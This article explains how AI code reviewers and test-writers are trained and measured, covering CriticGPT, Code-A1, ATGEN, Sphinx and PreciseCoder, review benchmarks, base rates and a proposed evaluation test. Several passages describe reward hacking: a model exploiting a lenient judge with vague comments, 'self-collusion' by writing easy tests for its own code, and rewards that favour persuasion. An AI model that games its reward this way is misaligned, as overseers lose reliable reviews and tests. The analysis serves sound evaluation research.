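In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it had trained to review code written by ChatGPT. (Despite its name it was a reviewer, since it examined code and not other reviews.) OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters were overlooking faults in its code. A model that pointed the faults out might make the ratings more accurate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

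1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise looked for a trickier bug.
3. The same contractor ranked four reviews of the altered code: three by models, and their own description of the bug. They also noted whether each review caught the planted bug, left out a severe problem, included a nitpick or invented a problem.
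4. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings.
5. CriticGPT wrote reviews, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring reviews more likely.

Planting a bug makes the ranking more reliable because a contractor who knows of one real bug can easily tell whether a review mentions it. On unaltered code, two contractors often disagreed about which of two reviews was better. Models that OpenAI trained only on such comparisons did far worse, even at finding natural bugs.

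### Trading thoroughness against invented faults

Reviews that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues handled this with a search that runs each time CriticGPT writes a review. The search makes the model begin by quoting a passage of the code and commenting on it. It does this four times, keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, and makes the model extend each with another quotation. After four rounds there are 28 candidate reviews. The search picks the one with the highest total of

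reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate review makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes four comments, one of them doubtful, and scores 0.7. The length modifier is multiplied by the number of comments and added to the score. A modifier of 0.1 gives the short review the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1, while a modifier of 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.5 to 1.4. An operator can therefore use the modifier to adjust the reporting threshold without retraining the model. The team tried four settings, which produced an average of two, three, four and five comments.

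The team did not know which setting would help the raters most, because collecting ratings and training a separate model for each setting was too expensive. The search also makes it hard to produce a review that reports nothing, since every candidate starts by quoting a passage to comment on. This is tolerable when a rater deletes the bad comments, but it would be a serious defect in a reviewer of ordinary pull requests, most of which may be fine.

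### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to another contractor's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs (ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had caught) and in more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT both caught more planted bugs than the contractors, CriticGPT many more, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computation in a model's initial training to match CriticGPT's gain without the special training.

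The contractors still invented far fewer problems than either model. The best compromise was to have a contractor edit CriticGPT's review, usually by deleting comments. These teams wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its review agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a review, a second contractor marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The gap is encouraging but exaggerates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those contractors had just read an argument against the answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers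 sometimes make labeling mistakes after reading about a bug that doesn't exist.

Training on planted bugs also shaped what CriticGPT looked for. Before the search was added, it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Contractors trying to hide a bug probably think of different mistakes from those a model makes by accident.

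CriticGPT's reviews did not significantly help contractors with hard programming contest problems either. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running them. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reviews didn't help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while CriticGPT got one attempt to review it.

Maja Trębacz, who devised the search, later worked on OpenAI's deployed reviewer. She and her colleagues wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained answers and could not search a repository or run the code. The later reviewer can do both, reasons before it answers, and has explicit targets for precision and speed.

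### An author and a tester with opposed rewards

A model scored CriticGPT by guessing what a contractor would prefer. A test gives firmer evidence because a computer can run it. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models together, an author that writes code and a tester that tries to break it. Both start as copies of the same small open model. The author writes eight solutions to a problem. The tester reads a solution and writes tests aimed at it, five of which count toward the score. For each test, the tester must supply both the input and the expected answer.

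The trainers also check the tests against a known correct solution to each problem. A test is valid if its input runs, doesn't repeat an earlier test, and comes with the right answer. If only the answer is wrong, the trainers correct it and use the test anyway, but the tester gets no credit for validity.

Let N be the share of the new tests that the author's solution passes, and V the share of the tester's tests that are valid. H is the share that the solution passes of the old tests, a stored collection of tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed. The rewards are

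author = ½ × (H + N)

tester = ½ × V + ½ × ½ × (H − N + 1)

The tester therefore gains when its new tests are harder for the solution than the old ones. (Before any old tests exist, the author's reward is N, and 1 − N takes the place of the tester's second half.) Suppose a solution passes 80% of the old tests, and compare three sets of five new ones:

| New tests | N | V | Author's reward | Tester's reward |
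|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and all valid | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hard, and all valid | 40% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Hard, but three answers are wrong | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A single model should not write both the code and the tests, because its total reward, the sum of the last two columns, would be 1.60 with easy tests and 1.45 with hard ones. It would therefore do better by writing easy tests, which Wang and colleagues call self-collusion. The usual precaution is to hide the code from the model when it writes tests, but then it can't aim them at a particular weakness. Two separate models don't share a total reward, so the tester can safely read the code. The experiments don't show collusion happening, because the single-model version that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison already had the code hidden.

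The table gives the average score on three sets of programming problems, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Size | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | One model in both roles, code hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

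Code-A1 came first at every model size, but its lead over human-written tests was one point or less and shrank to almost nothing for the largest model. It is still useful because it needs no human-written tests. Letting the tester see the code also mattered. When Wang and colleagues hid the code from the tester at the smallest size, the code-writing model's average fell from 57.0 to 55.0.

In one problem, the task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. The author's solution passed all the human-written tests, but it reported the same set more than once if the list contained enough repeated numbers. Through training, the tester learned to propose lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which expose the bug.

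The tester's overall scores are less impressive. Wang and colleagues found that at the largest size, with five tests, its answers were right 37% of the time and its tests caught 53% of deliberately altered programs. The single model that had never seen the code scored 35% and 56%. Because so many of the tester's answers are wrong, a programmer with no correct solution to check the tests against would often investigate failures caused by mistakes in the tests.

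Half of the tester's reward depends on validity. When Wang and colleagues removed that half, the tester produced difficult tests more by luck than by skill, and a score that multiplies its two abilities fell from 7.1 to 3.9 at the smallest size. When they rewarded validity alone, the tester learned to write trivial tests.

### Harder and harder programs to break

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained only the tester and made its targets harder as it improved. The tester is given a problem and a faulty program, and proposes one input with the expected answer. If that test exposes the bug, GPT-4o-mini writes new solutions to the problem. If one of them passes the tester's latest test but fails the problem's full set of human-written tests, it becomes the next target.

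The tester was trained on GPT-4o-mini's genuine mistakes. Asking the model to write bugs on purpose would have taken less computation, but a tester trained on those might learn to spot artificial bugs rather than real ones. CriticGPT's planted bugs had this weakness.

The reward has three equal parts: the expected answer is right, the test breaks the faulty program, and the output follows the required format. The tester earns the second part only if it has earned the first, so it gets nothing for breaking a program with a wrong answer. Li and colleagues then tried several testers on 911 faulty programs:

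| Tester | Expected answer right | Answer right and program broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), untrained | 27% | 14% |
| UTGen, the same size, trained to imitate example tests | 32% | 16% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 trained with the reward on a fixed set of programs | 72% | 34% |
| ATGen, the same with harder and harder programs | 74% | 37% |

GPT-4-turbo was already old when the study appeared, so the comparison with it matters little now. Of the 23-point gain over the untrained model, about 20 points came from the reward and three from the harder programs. Those three points amount to about 27 programs, and chance may explain some of them.

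Li and colleagues also tested whether a better mix of rewards could make the harder programs unnecessary. When they rewarded right answers and program-breaking inputs separately, 63% of the inputs broke the program but only 45% of the answers were right. When they rewarded only tests that did both, 48% of the inputs broke the program and 68% of the answers were right. In each case about 30% of the tests were usable, meaning that the answer was right and the program failed. Odd inputs are the most likely to break a program, but their right answers are also the hardest to work out. Changing the reward moved the tester along this trade-off, much as changing the instructions moved the reviewers in the wording experiments.

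Searching longer for harder programs had a similar effect. With 30 tries per target instead of ten, the share of inputs that broke the program rose from 48% to 50%, and the share of correct answers fell from 74% to 71%.

### Why written reviews are harder to score

In both projects, the trainers check every claim by running the input on the correct solution, to see whether the expected answer is right, and then on the author's program, to see whether it fails. A written finding such as "another server may start the same job" gives no input to run, so somebody has to judge whether it is true, and a model in training will learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. If the judge is lenient about vague remarks, the model can write "consider validating the input" on every change and be rewarded whenever some input did need validating.

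Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, tried to narrow the judge's task. They built their training material from pull requests that popular projects had already merged:

1. A language model reads what a pull request was meant to do and writes its own version of the change.
2. A language model compares this version with the one that the project merged, and turns the differences into review comments.
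3. From these differences it also derives a checklist of points that a thorough reviewer would raise, such as a missing check for an empty field.
4. In training, the reviewer's score is the share of the checklist that its review covers, multiplied by a length factor. The factor is 1 for a review of reasonable length and falls as the review grows much longer than the reference.

A review that covers three of four points at a reasonable length scores 0.75, while a rambling one that covers all four but has a length factor of 0.5 scores 0.5. When the length factor was removed, the reviews became extremely wordy, and a measure of how closely their wording matched the reference reviews fell from 11.5 to 3.3. Coverage hardly changed, at 25.4 against 25.7 for the full method, so a team that looked only at coverage would have missed the problem.

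Reward training improved the score modestly. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 25.2 before any training, 28.4 after imitating example reviews, and 30.2 after reward training. A version of GPT-4o that had only imitated examples scored highest, at 41.1. Replacing the checklist with a language model's general opinion of the review lowered the smaller model's score by only 0.6, so the experiment gives little evidence that the checklist made a large difference.

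The checklist is also biased because it treats the merged version as correct. If a model rounded prices differently from the online shop's programmers, but equally well, the checklist could still require the reviewer to raise the difference. An invented fault lowers the score only by making the review longer, so the reviewer can include one short false alarm without lowering its score.

Zhang and colleagues included correct changes in 50 of the 500 benchmark cases for each programming language, and the only right response to these is "No comment". But they count for a tenth of the final score, so a reviewer that objects to every correct change could still get 90 out of 100.

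### Learning to leave correct code alone

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when training includes no correct code. Its models receive a program and return a repaired version. Every training program had a single-line bug, and the ordinary reward was 1 if the returned program passed its tests and 0 if it didn't. The researchers then gave the models 1,512 correct programs and counted how many came back unchanged. The table shows the results for their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, and for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

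| Model | Faulty programs repaired | Lines edited on average | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 15.3 | 31% | 19% |
| Rewarded for passing tests | 55% | 13.8 | 19% | 18% |
| PreciseCoder | 55% | 3.0 | 48% | 14% |
| Rewarded for passing tests, with correct programs added | 51% | 3.8 | 74% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 4.1 | 48% | 9% |

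Training on test results alone made the model better at repairing code but also more likely to change code that was already correct. The reward did not penalize unnecessary edits, and every training example contained a bug. The effect also appeared in larger models, but was weaker. The share of correct programs left unchanged fell from 37% to 31% at 9 billion parameters and from 31% to 27% at 27 billion.

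PreciseCoder adds a second part to the reward, which measures whether each edit was needed. The trainers have a reference repair for every bug. They take the reference repair, replace its fix for one bug with the model's own edit, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model has repaired that bug. Recall is then the share of bugs repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repairs required. The reward is

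⅔ × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + ⅓ × F1

where F1 combines precision and recall, as in the earlier comparison of reviewers. Suppose a bug sits on one line. A model that changes only that line earns 1. A model that fixes it and rewrites three other lines has a precision of about 25% and an F1 of 0.4, so it earns 0.8. A reward for passing tests would give both models 1. (Training also rescales the two parts before combining them, and tolerates a few extra lines.)

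With this reward, the small model repaired as many faulty programs as before and left two and a half times as many correct ones unchanged. That is better than raising the reporting threshold, which would have reduced the number of repairs. The model had never seen a correct program in training, and it still changed more than half of the correct programs it was given.

Adding about one correct program to the training set for every five faulty ones reduced needless edits more than any other remedy. But it also lowered repair performance by four or five points, so part of the improvement may come from a higher threshold for editing. Nobody has reported combining this method with PreciseCoder's reward.

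Changing the prompt also had a large effect. The usual prompt did not mention that the code might be correct. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to check for a bug first and return the program unchanged if they found none, the untrained small model left 68% of correct programs alone, up from 31%. The model rewarded for passing tests left only 51% alone, so the tendency to change correct code that it had picked up in training partly persisted. This test covered only correct programs, so it doesn't show how many real bugs the models would have missed.

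The models' written reasoning suggests how the restraint works. On correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model proposed possible bugs about six times as often per thousand words as the untrained version. The more it proposed, the more likely it was to return the program unchanged, apparently because it tested and rejected each one. But it reached its limit of roughly 16,000 reasoning tokens on 99% of these programs, so some of the restraint may come from running out of tokens before it settled on a bug. A reviewer that needs that much computation to approve a correct change would be expensive to run on every pull request.

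### Four rewards on the same ten changes

A repair is itself evidence of a fault, but a reviewer that only comments needs some other reward. The table uses the online shop's ten changes, four of them faulty, to show what four simple rewards would encourage. The reviewer that reports five changes has the threshold of 50 from the first section, and the one that reports two has a threshold of 75. The last row assumes that the author accepts a finding only if the fault is real.

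| Reward | Reports all ten | Reports five | Reports two | Reports none | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | To report everything |
| Verdict correct | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | To guess the likelier verdict, for any reason or none |
| Findings minus false alarms | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | To report whatever is more likely right than wrong, however trivial |
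| Author's acceptance | 40% | 60% | 100% | No score | To report little, and only what authors readily accept |

The reviewer that reports two changes scores highest under three of the four rewards, even though it misses the change that lets customers refund their own orders. Weighting the third reward by severity, as in the threshold formula, changes the result. Suppose the refund fault would take 300 minutes to clean up and each of the other faults 40. As before, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm takes 20 more. Reporting two changes then gives a reward of 60 minutes, while reporting the seven most suspicious changes, including the refund change, gives 290.

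That reward requires a way to check whether each reported fault is real. Planting a fault solves only part of this problem, because the trainers know about that fault but not about others the code may contain. If the reviewer reports a real bug that nobody planted, an automatic score counts it as a false alarm. CriticGPT's contractors could correct for this by hand, and they occasionally judged a model's review more helpful than their own description of the bug.

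Rewarding a model for its verdict avoids the need to judge individual findings. In *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a model reads two to five programs for the same problem, without running them, and exactly one is fully correct. It earns 1 for picking that program and 0 for picking any other, and loses 1 for a badly formatted answer. Since every list contains one correct program, the model can't earn anything by accepting or rejecting them all. But a reviewer sees each pull request alone, so trainers who used single changes would have to balance faulty and correct ones, or the model could learn to approve every change.

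Rewarding only the verdict also leaves out the reasons, which in Jin and Chen's experiment were often wrong even when the verdict was right. McAleese and colleagues found another sign that verdicts and explanations can differ in accuracy. They trained separate models only to say whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, reviewers that had to describe a fault still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

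Acceptance by the code's author is the easiest score to collect, because nobody else has to judge the reviewer's comments. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, evaluates its review bot by the share of its suggestions that end up in the merged code (*The Verification Stack*, 2026). Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of the reactions to their reviewer's comments are positive. Both companies present these figures as measurements of a working product, and they are informative for that purpose. As a training signal, however, acceptance would reward a reviewer for being persuasive as well as for being right, and it would mean little if the author were a coding agent that accepts nearly everything.

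## Measuring whether the reviewer finds faults

A reviewer's output contains its findings but not its misses. To count misses, somebody needs a list of the code's faults from another source, and most disagreements about how to measure a reviewer come down to which list to trust. The companies that sell review tools have not agreed on one. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed their published benchmarks and found that each company used its own data and came out ahead. (The post appeared on the site of DeepSource, which sells such a tool and had recently published benchmarks of its own.)

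### Agreement with human reviewers

SWE-PRBench, on which Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic in *Adversarial Review*, takes its list from people. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories and treated the comments that human reviewers had made at the time as the issues to find. Scoring works as follows:

1. A model reads the change and reports about four to six problems, each tied to a line of code.
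2. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares each report with the human comments. It labels a report "confirmed" if a person raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is true but nobody raised it, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code the model never saw.
3. A program pairs each confirmed report with one human comment at most, so five versions of the same remark earn credit once.
4. The score adds recall (with a weight of 0.40), precision (0.25) and three smaller measures of quality. It subtracts penalties for fabrication (0.25), repetition (0.15) and an excess of plausible reports (0.10).

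Kumar ran eight models on 100 of the pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. They fabricated between 19% (GPT-4o) and 42% (Llama 3.3) of their reports. Most of these models were old by late 2026, so the scores are less useful now than the method.

All eight models scored lower when the prompt also contained excerpts from the surrounding code and tests, whereas OpenAI found that its reviewer improved with access to the whole repository. This may be because Kumar's models received excerpts chosen by a program, in a prompt of at most 2,500 tokens, and could not look anything up. The result therefore supports letting a reviewer investigate, but is only weak evidence for withholding the rest of the code.

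Scoring a reviewer on its agreement with people rewards it for commenting as they do. In the Microsoft sample described earlier, only 14% of human comments concerned defects, so a reviewer could agree with people quite often while discussing names and layout. If every human reviewer missed a fault, a model that finds it gets no credit toward recall. Kumar also kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, so making no comment was never the right answer.

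The benchmark has no human baseline. Kumar estimates that a second human reviewer would find 50–70% of the issues, citing Bacchelli and Bird, but their study surveyed programmers and classified review comments rather than measuring how many issues reviewers find. A baseline would require a second group of people to review the same changes. The judge is also imprecise. A blind second check of 30 of its decisions agreed with 25 of them, and another judge model agreed with it on 79% of 127 reports. A small lead on this benchmark could therefore come from the judge's errors.

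### Faults that surfaced after merging

Users eventually find some of the faults that reviewers missed, and these can also serve as a list. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each of which comes with a repair. They used the edit history of the repaired lines to find the pull request that had last changed them. They dropped faults that a model judged impossible to spot from the code and those traced to more than one pull request, which left 174. A reviewer reads the old pull request, and three judge models decide whether any of the reviewer's comments identifies the fault that surfaced later.

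The best two of the nine systems, one using GPT-5.2 and the other GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the faults. In both, the model criticized and revised its own review. They found 46% and 49% of the severe faults, respectively, compared with 27% and 26% of the medium ones. All of these faults had survived whatever review the projects gave them, so the original human reviewers had found none of them.

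The method has weaknesses. The last change to touch a line may only have reformatted it, in which case the reviewer is looking for a fault that an earlier change introduced. Every pull request contains a known fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often a reviewer complains about correct changes. Judging was also difficult. When three expert developers labeled the same 60 comments, agreement between any two ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. Pereira and colleagues therefore advise comparing reviewers only under the same judge.

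A team can also count the faults that escape its own review. This is the only everyday measure that includes misses, but it is slow, and it omits any fault that nobody notices or traces to a change. It also depends on how many faults the author model introduces. Suppose a new author model introduces 50 faults a month instead of 100, while the reviewer's recall falls from 80% to 70%. Escaped faults fall from 20 to 15, so the reviewer appears to have improved. The count also doesn't penalize blocking good changes, so a reviewer that blocked every change would have no escapes.

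### Measures that leave out misses

Most of the figures that companies publish about deployed reviewers can be calculated without a list of faults. One example is the share of comments acted on, which OpenAI reports. Meta has another, for a tool that mainly looks for maintainability problems. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which one model collects possible issues and a second scores each from 0 to 10. Programmers see only the issues that score high enough and pass some hand-written rules. More than 5,000 engineers have the tool, and about 60% of its weekly ratings are "helpful". The operator could probably raise that percentage by raising the cutoff, even if the first model found nothing new.

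The share of findings that programmers mark incorrect also leaves out missed faults, because a miss is not a finding. Suppose a month's changes contain 100 faults. One reviewer reports ten of them and nothing else, so programmers mark 0% of its findings incorrect. Another reports 80 faults along with four false alarms, so programmers mark about 5% incorrect. The first reviewer looks better by this measure, even though it missed 90 faults and the second missed 20. Anthropic's figure of under 1% is therefore compatible with almost any recall.

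In a study by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found 8.1% of the known faults. GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.2 on faults found but scored 17 points lower on usefulness.

### Planted faults

Planting a fault immediately gives a team a known answer to check the reviewer against. But the reviewer may become good at finding the kinds of fault people like to plant, as CriticGPT did. A planted change may also do no harm, in which case a reviewer that ignores it has made no mistake. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which inserts bugs into machine-learning programs, measures each bug's effect on the program's results and keeps separate lists for bugs that cause harm, bugs with no effect and bugs that improve the results.

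*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how coding agents repair rule violations, set the scoring rule for each planted fault before anyone opened the pull request, and confirmed that the rule detected the fault in the changed code but not in the original. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to decide afterward that a vague comment was close enough.

### How common the faults are

The same reviewer can look excellent or useless depending on the code it receives. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. Over 1,000 changes it produces the following:

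| Faulty changes | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A benchmark in which half the changes are faulty gives a higher precision than most working teams will see. A team that switches to a better author model may also wrongly conclude that its reviewer has got worse. If faulty changes fall from 20% to 5%, the reviewer must cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2% to keep its precision at 67%.

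The share of faulty changes depends on what a team counts as a fault. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers could ask for changes because the code didn't work, broke something else or was of poor quality. As the title indicates, they would not have accepted many of the pull requests that passed the tests. A team that counts poor quality as a fault will find many more of its changes faulty than one that counts only failures.

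### People miss what they rarely see

People also search differently when faults are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures and varied how many of the pictures contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures had one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

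Doctors show the same pattern with real images. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the same cases appeared in a session with many cancers. The researchers chose the cases for the study, so the 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have little voluntary control over this effect, and reminding themselves that the search is important does not help. That is a reason to doubt that telling a human reviewer to be careful will help much.

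The chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game imitating airport baggage screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A programmer who catches missing empty-list checks every week may therefore still overlook a rare fault, such as a change that lets customers refund themselves.

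Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people adapt to rare targets by answering faster, and that they could readily avoid many of the misses if allowed to correct their answers. Later work found that allowing corrections helps in easy searches but much less in hard ones, which code review resembles more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for common and rare targets, and their title gives their main explanation, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

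### Whether planted faults keep people alert

If rarity causes misses, planting faults should reduce them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling people afterward whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

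*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner result. Its 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. About half the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among these, each with a T that the program pointed out afterward. The rest got a burst like Wolfe's. Both groups then found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mostly on the kind the researchers had planted more often.

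The results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared two people reading every image with one person reading each image plus many planted targets, at the same total workload. In the experiment with more realistic images, the planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. Each condition had only 13 or 14 first readers. They also cite two studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of airport baggage screeners, in which bursts of targets did improve d′.

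Airport security is the closest thing to a large-scale test. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Authorities use it mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues think it may also improve detection directly, but this is still a conjecture.

None of these experiments involved programmers, and a pull request takes much longer to read than a picture of letters. At Becker's ratio of one planted target to five real displays, the online shop would need 20 planted changes for every 100 real ones. At half an hour each, reading them would take ten hours a month. The team would also have to make sure that no planted fault reached customers. If the improvement is as narrow as in the second experiment, planting would only help reviewers find faults like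 the planted ones.

### Whether rare faults affect models

A model that reviews each change in a fresh session can't grow used to seeing correct code, because it doesn't remember earlier reviews. But telling it that faults are rare can still affect its judgment. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, gave four model reviewers two patches for each of 360 issues, one that passed its tests and one that failed. When the prompt said that 10% of the patches fail rather than 50%, the average estimate that a patch would fail dropped by 9 to 24 points, depending on the model.

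A reviewer is right to report fewer faults when told that faults are rare. If a patch looks 80% likely to fail when half of all patches fail, the same evidence should make it look about 31% likely to fail when a tenth do. But a remark such as "most of our changes are fine" will also make a model report fewer faults, whether or not the change under review is fine.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) is the closest experiment on how models respond when they rarely encounter failures. It had three small models call a tool repeatedly and made the tool fail at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 5% of calls failed, and settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. This doesn't settle whether rarity affects noticing, because explanation length is a poor measure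 of it. A team whose agent reviews many changes in one session could check more directly by planting the same fault in the fifth change of one session and the fiftieth change of another.

### A test that a team can run

The weaknesses of each measure suggest a test that combines several of them:

1. **Build pairs.** For each bug the team has repaired, reconstruct the change that introduced it and make a second copy with the fault corrected. Plant faults of the kinds that seldom surface, such as the refund hole. Confirm with a test or a demonstration that each fault is present in one copy and absent from the other.
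2. **Mix in ordinary correct changes.** Choose ones that have been in use for months without needing repair. The corrected copies are harder for a reviewer to clear than ordinary code, so their false alarms need a separate count.
3. **Hide the answers.** Remove author names, branch names and any later history in which an agent could read the repair. Shuffle the changes, show each human reviewer only one copy of a pair, and start a new session for each change a model reviews. Don't tell the reviewers what share is faulty.
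4. **Repeat the runs.** Kudum and colleagues found that a change in the prompt moved estimates by 14 to 17 points on average, but only 2 to 7 points more than repeating an identical prompt did. Identical calls must therefore have differed by something like 10 points. Five runs on one fault are still evidence about one fault, so the team should average them.
5. **Judge findings blind.** Whoever decides whether a finding names the known fault shouldn't know which reviewer wrote it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that models judging code change their decisions in response to cues about order, authority and length.

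If a reviewer reports a real fault that nobody knew about, the team should add it to the list of known faults and rescore every reviewer, so that the report doesn't count as a false alarm.

### The counts that matter

Pairs of faulty and corrected copies make it easy to tell a better reviewer from one that just complains more. The table shows invented results for 100 pairs. A reviewer "reports" a faulty copy if it names the known fault, and "reports" a corrected copy if it makes any false claim about that copy.

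| What the reviewer reports | Current reviewer | Same reviewer, told to be skeptical | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty copy | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| Both copies | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| Only the corrected copy | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither copy | 45 | 23 | 26 |
| Recall | 50% | 72% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 37% | 15% |
| First row minus third row | 35 | 35 | 55 |

The skeptical instruction has the highest recall, but all of its additional catches are in pairs where it also objected to the corrected code, so they don't show that it understood the fault. With the new reviewer, more pairs fall in the first row. The last row is Youden's J in another form. If the false-alarm rates were the same on ordinary code and 5% of changes were faulty, the three reviewers would have a precision of about 15%, 9% and 20%.

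Reviewers with different thresholds are easier to compare if each attaches a probability to every finding. The team can then set each reviewer's cutoff so that they all raise the same number of false alarms, and compare their recall. The team should ask for the probability without mentioning how harmful a miss would be. When Kudum and colleagues told their reviewers that accepting a bad patch was ten times worse than rejecting a good one, the reviewers' estimates changed in no consistent direction, and the resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch.

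If a coding agent will act on the findings without a person checking them first, the team should also run the final programs and count repairs and new breakages separately, as Xiang and colleagues did.

Comparing two reviewers requires many faulty changes. Suppose the new reviewer catches 30 faults that the current one misses, and misses ten that the current one catches. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 comparisons. With a fifth as many faults, the split would be six to two, and chance would produce one at least that uneven almost three times in ten. The test also needs many correct changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* used 25 faulty pull requests and five correct ones, which may be enough for studying repairs. But a reviewer that raises no false alarms on five correct changes could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. With 100 correct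 changes, that limit falls to about 3%. Even at 3%, four in ten findings would be false if the reviewer caught 80% of faults and 5% of changes were faulty.

Results for severe faults and for model-written code need to be reported separately from the total, because either can get worse while the total improves. For instance, the recall of OpenAI's reviewer fell faster on model-written code when it had less computation. Each subset also needs enough faults to give a useful estimate. If 12 of the 100 faults are severe and the reviewer catches nine, its true recall on severe faults could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. A team that worries most about refunds should include a much larger share of severe faults than it normally sees, then weight the results by how common each kind is to estimate recall on everyday work.
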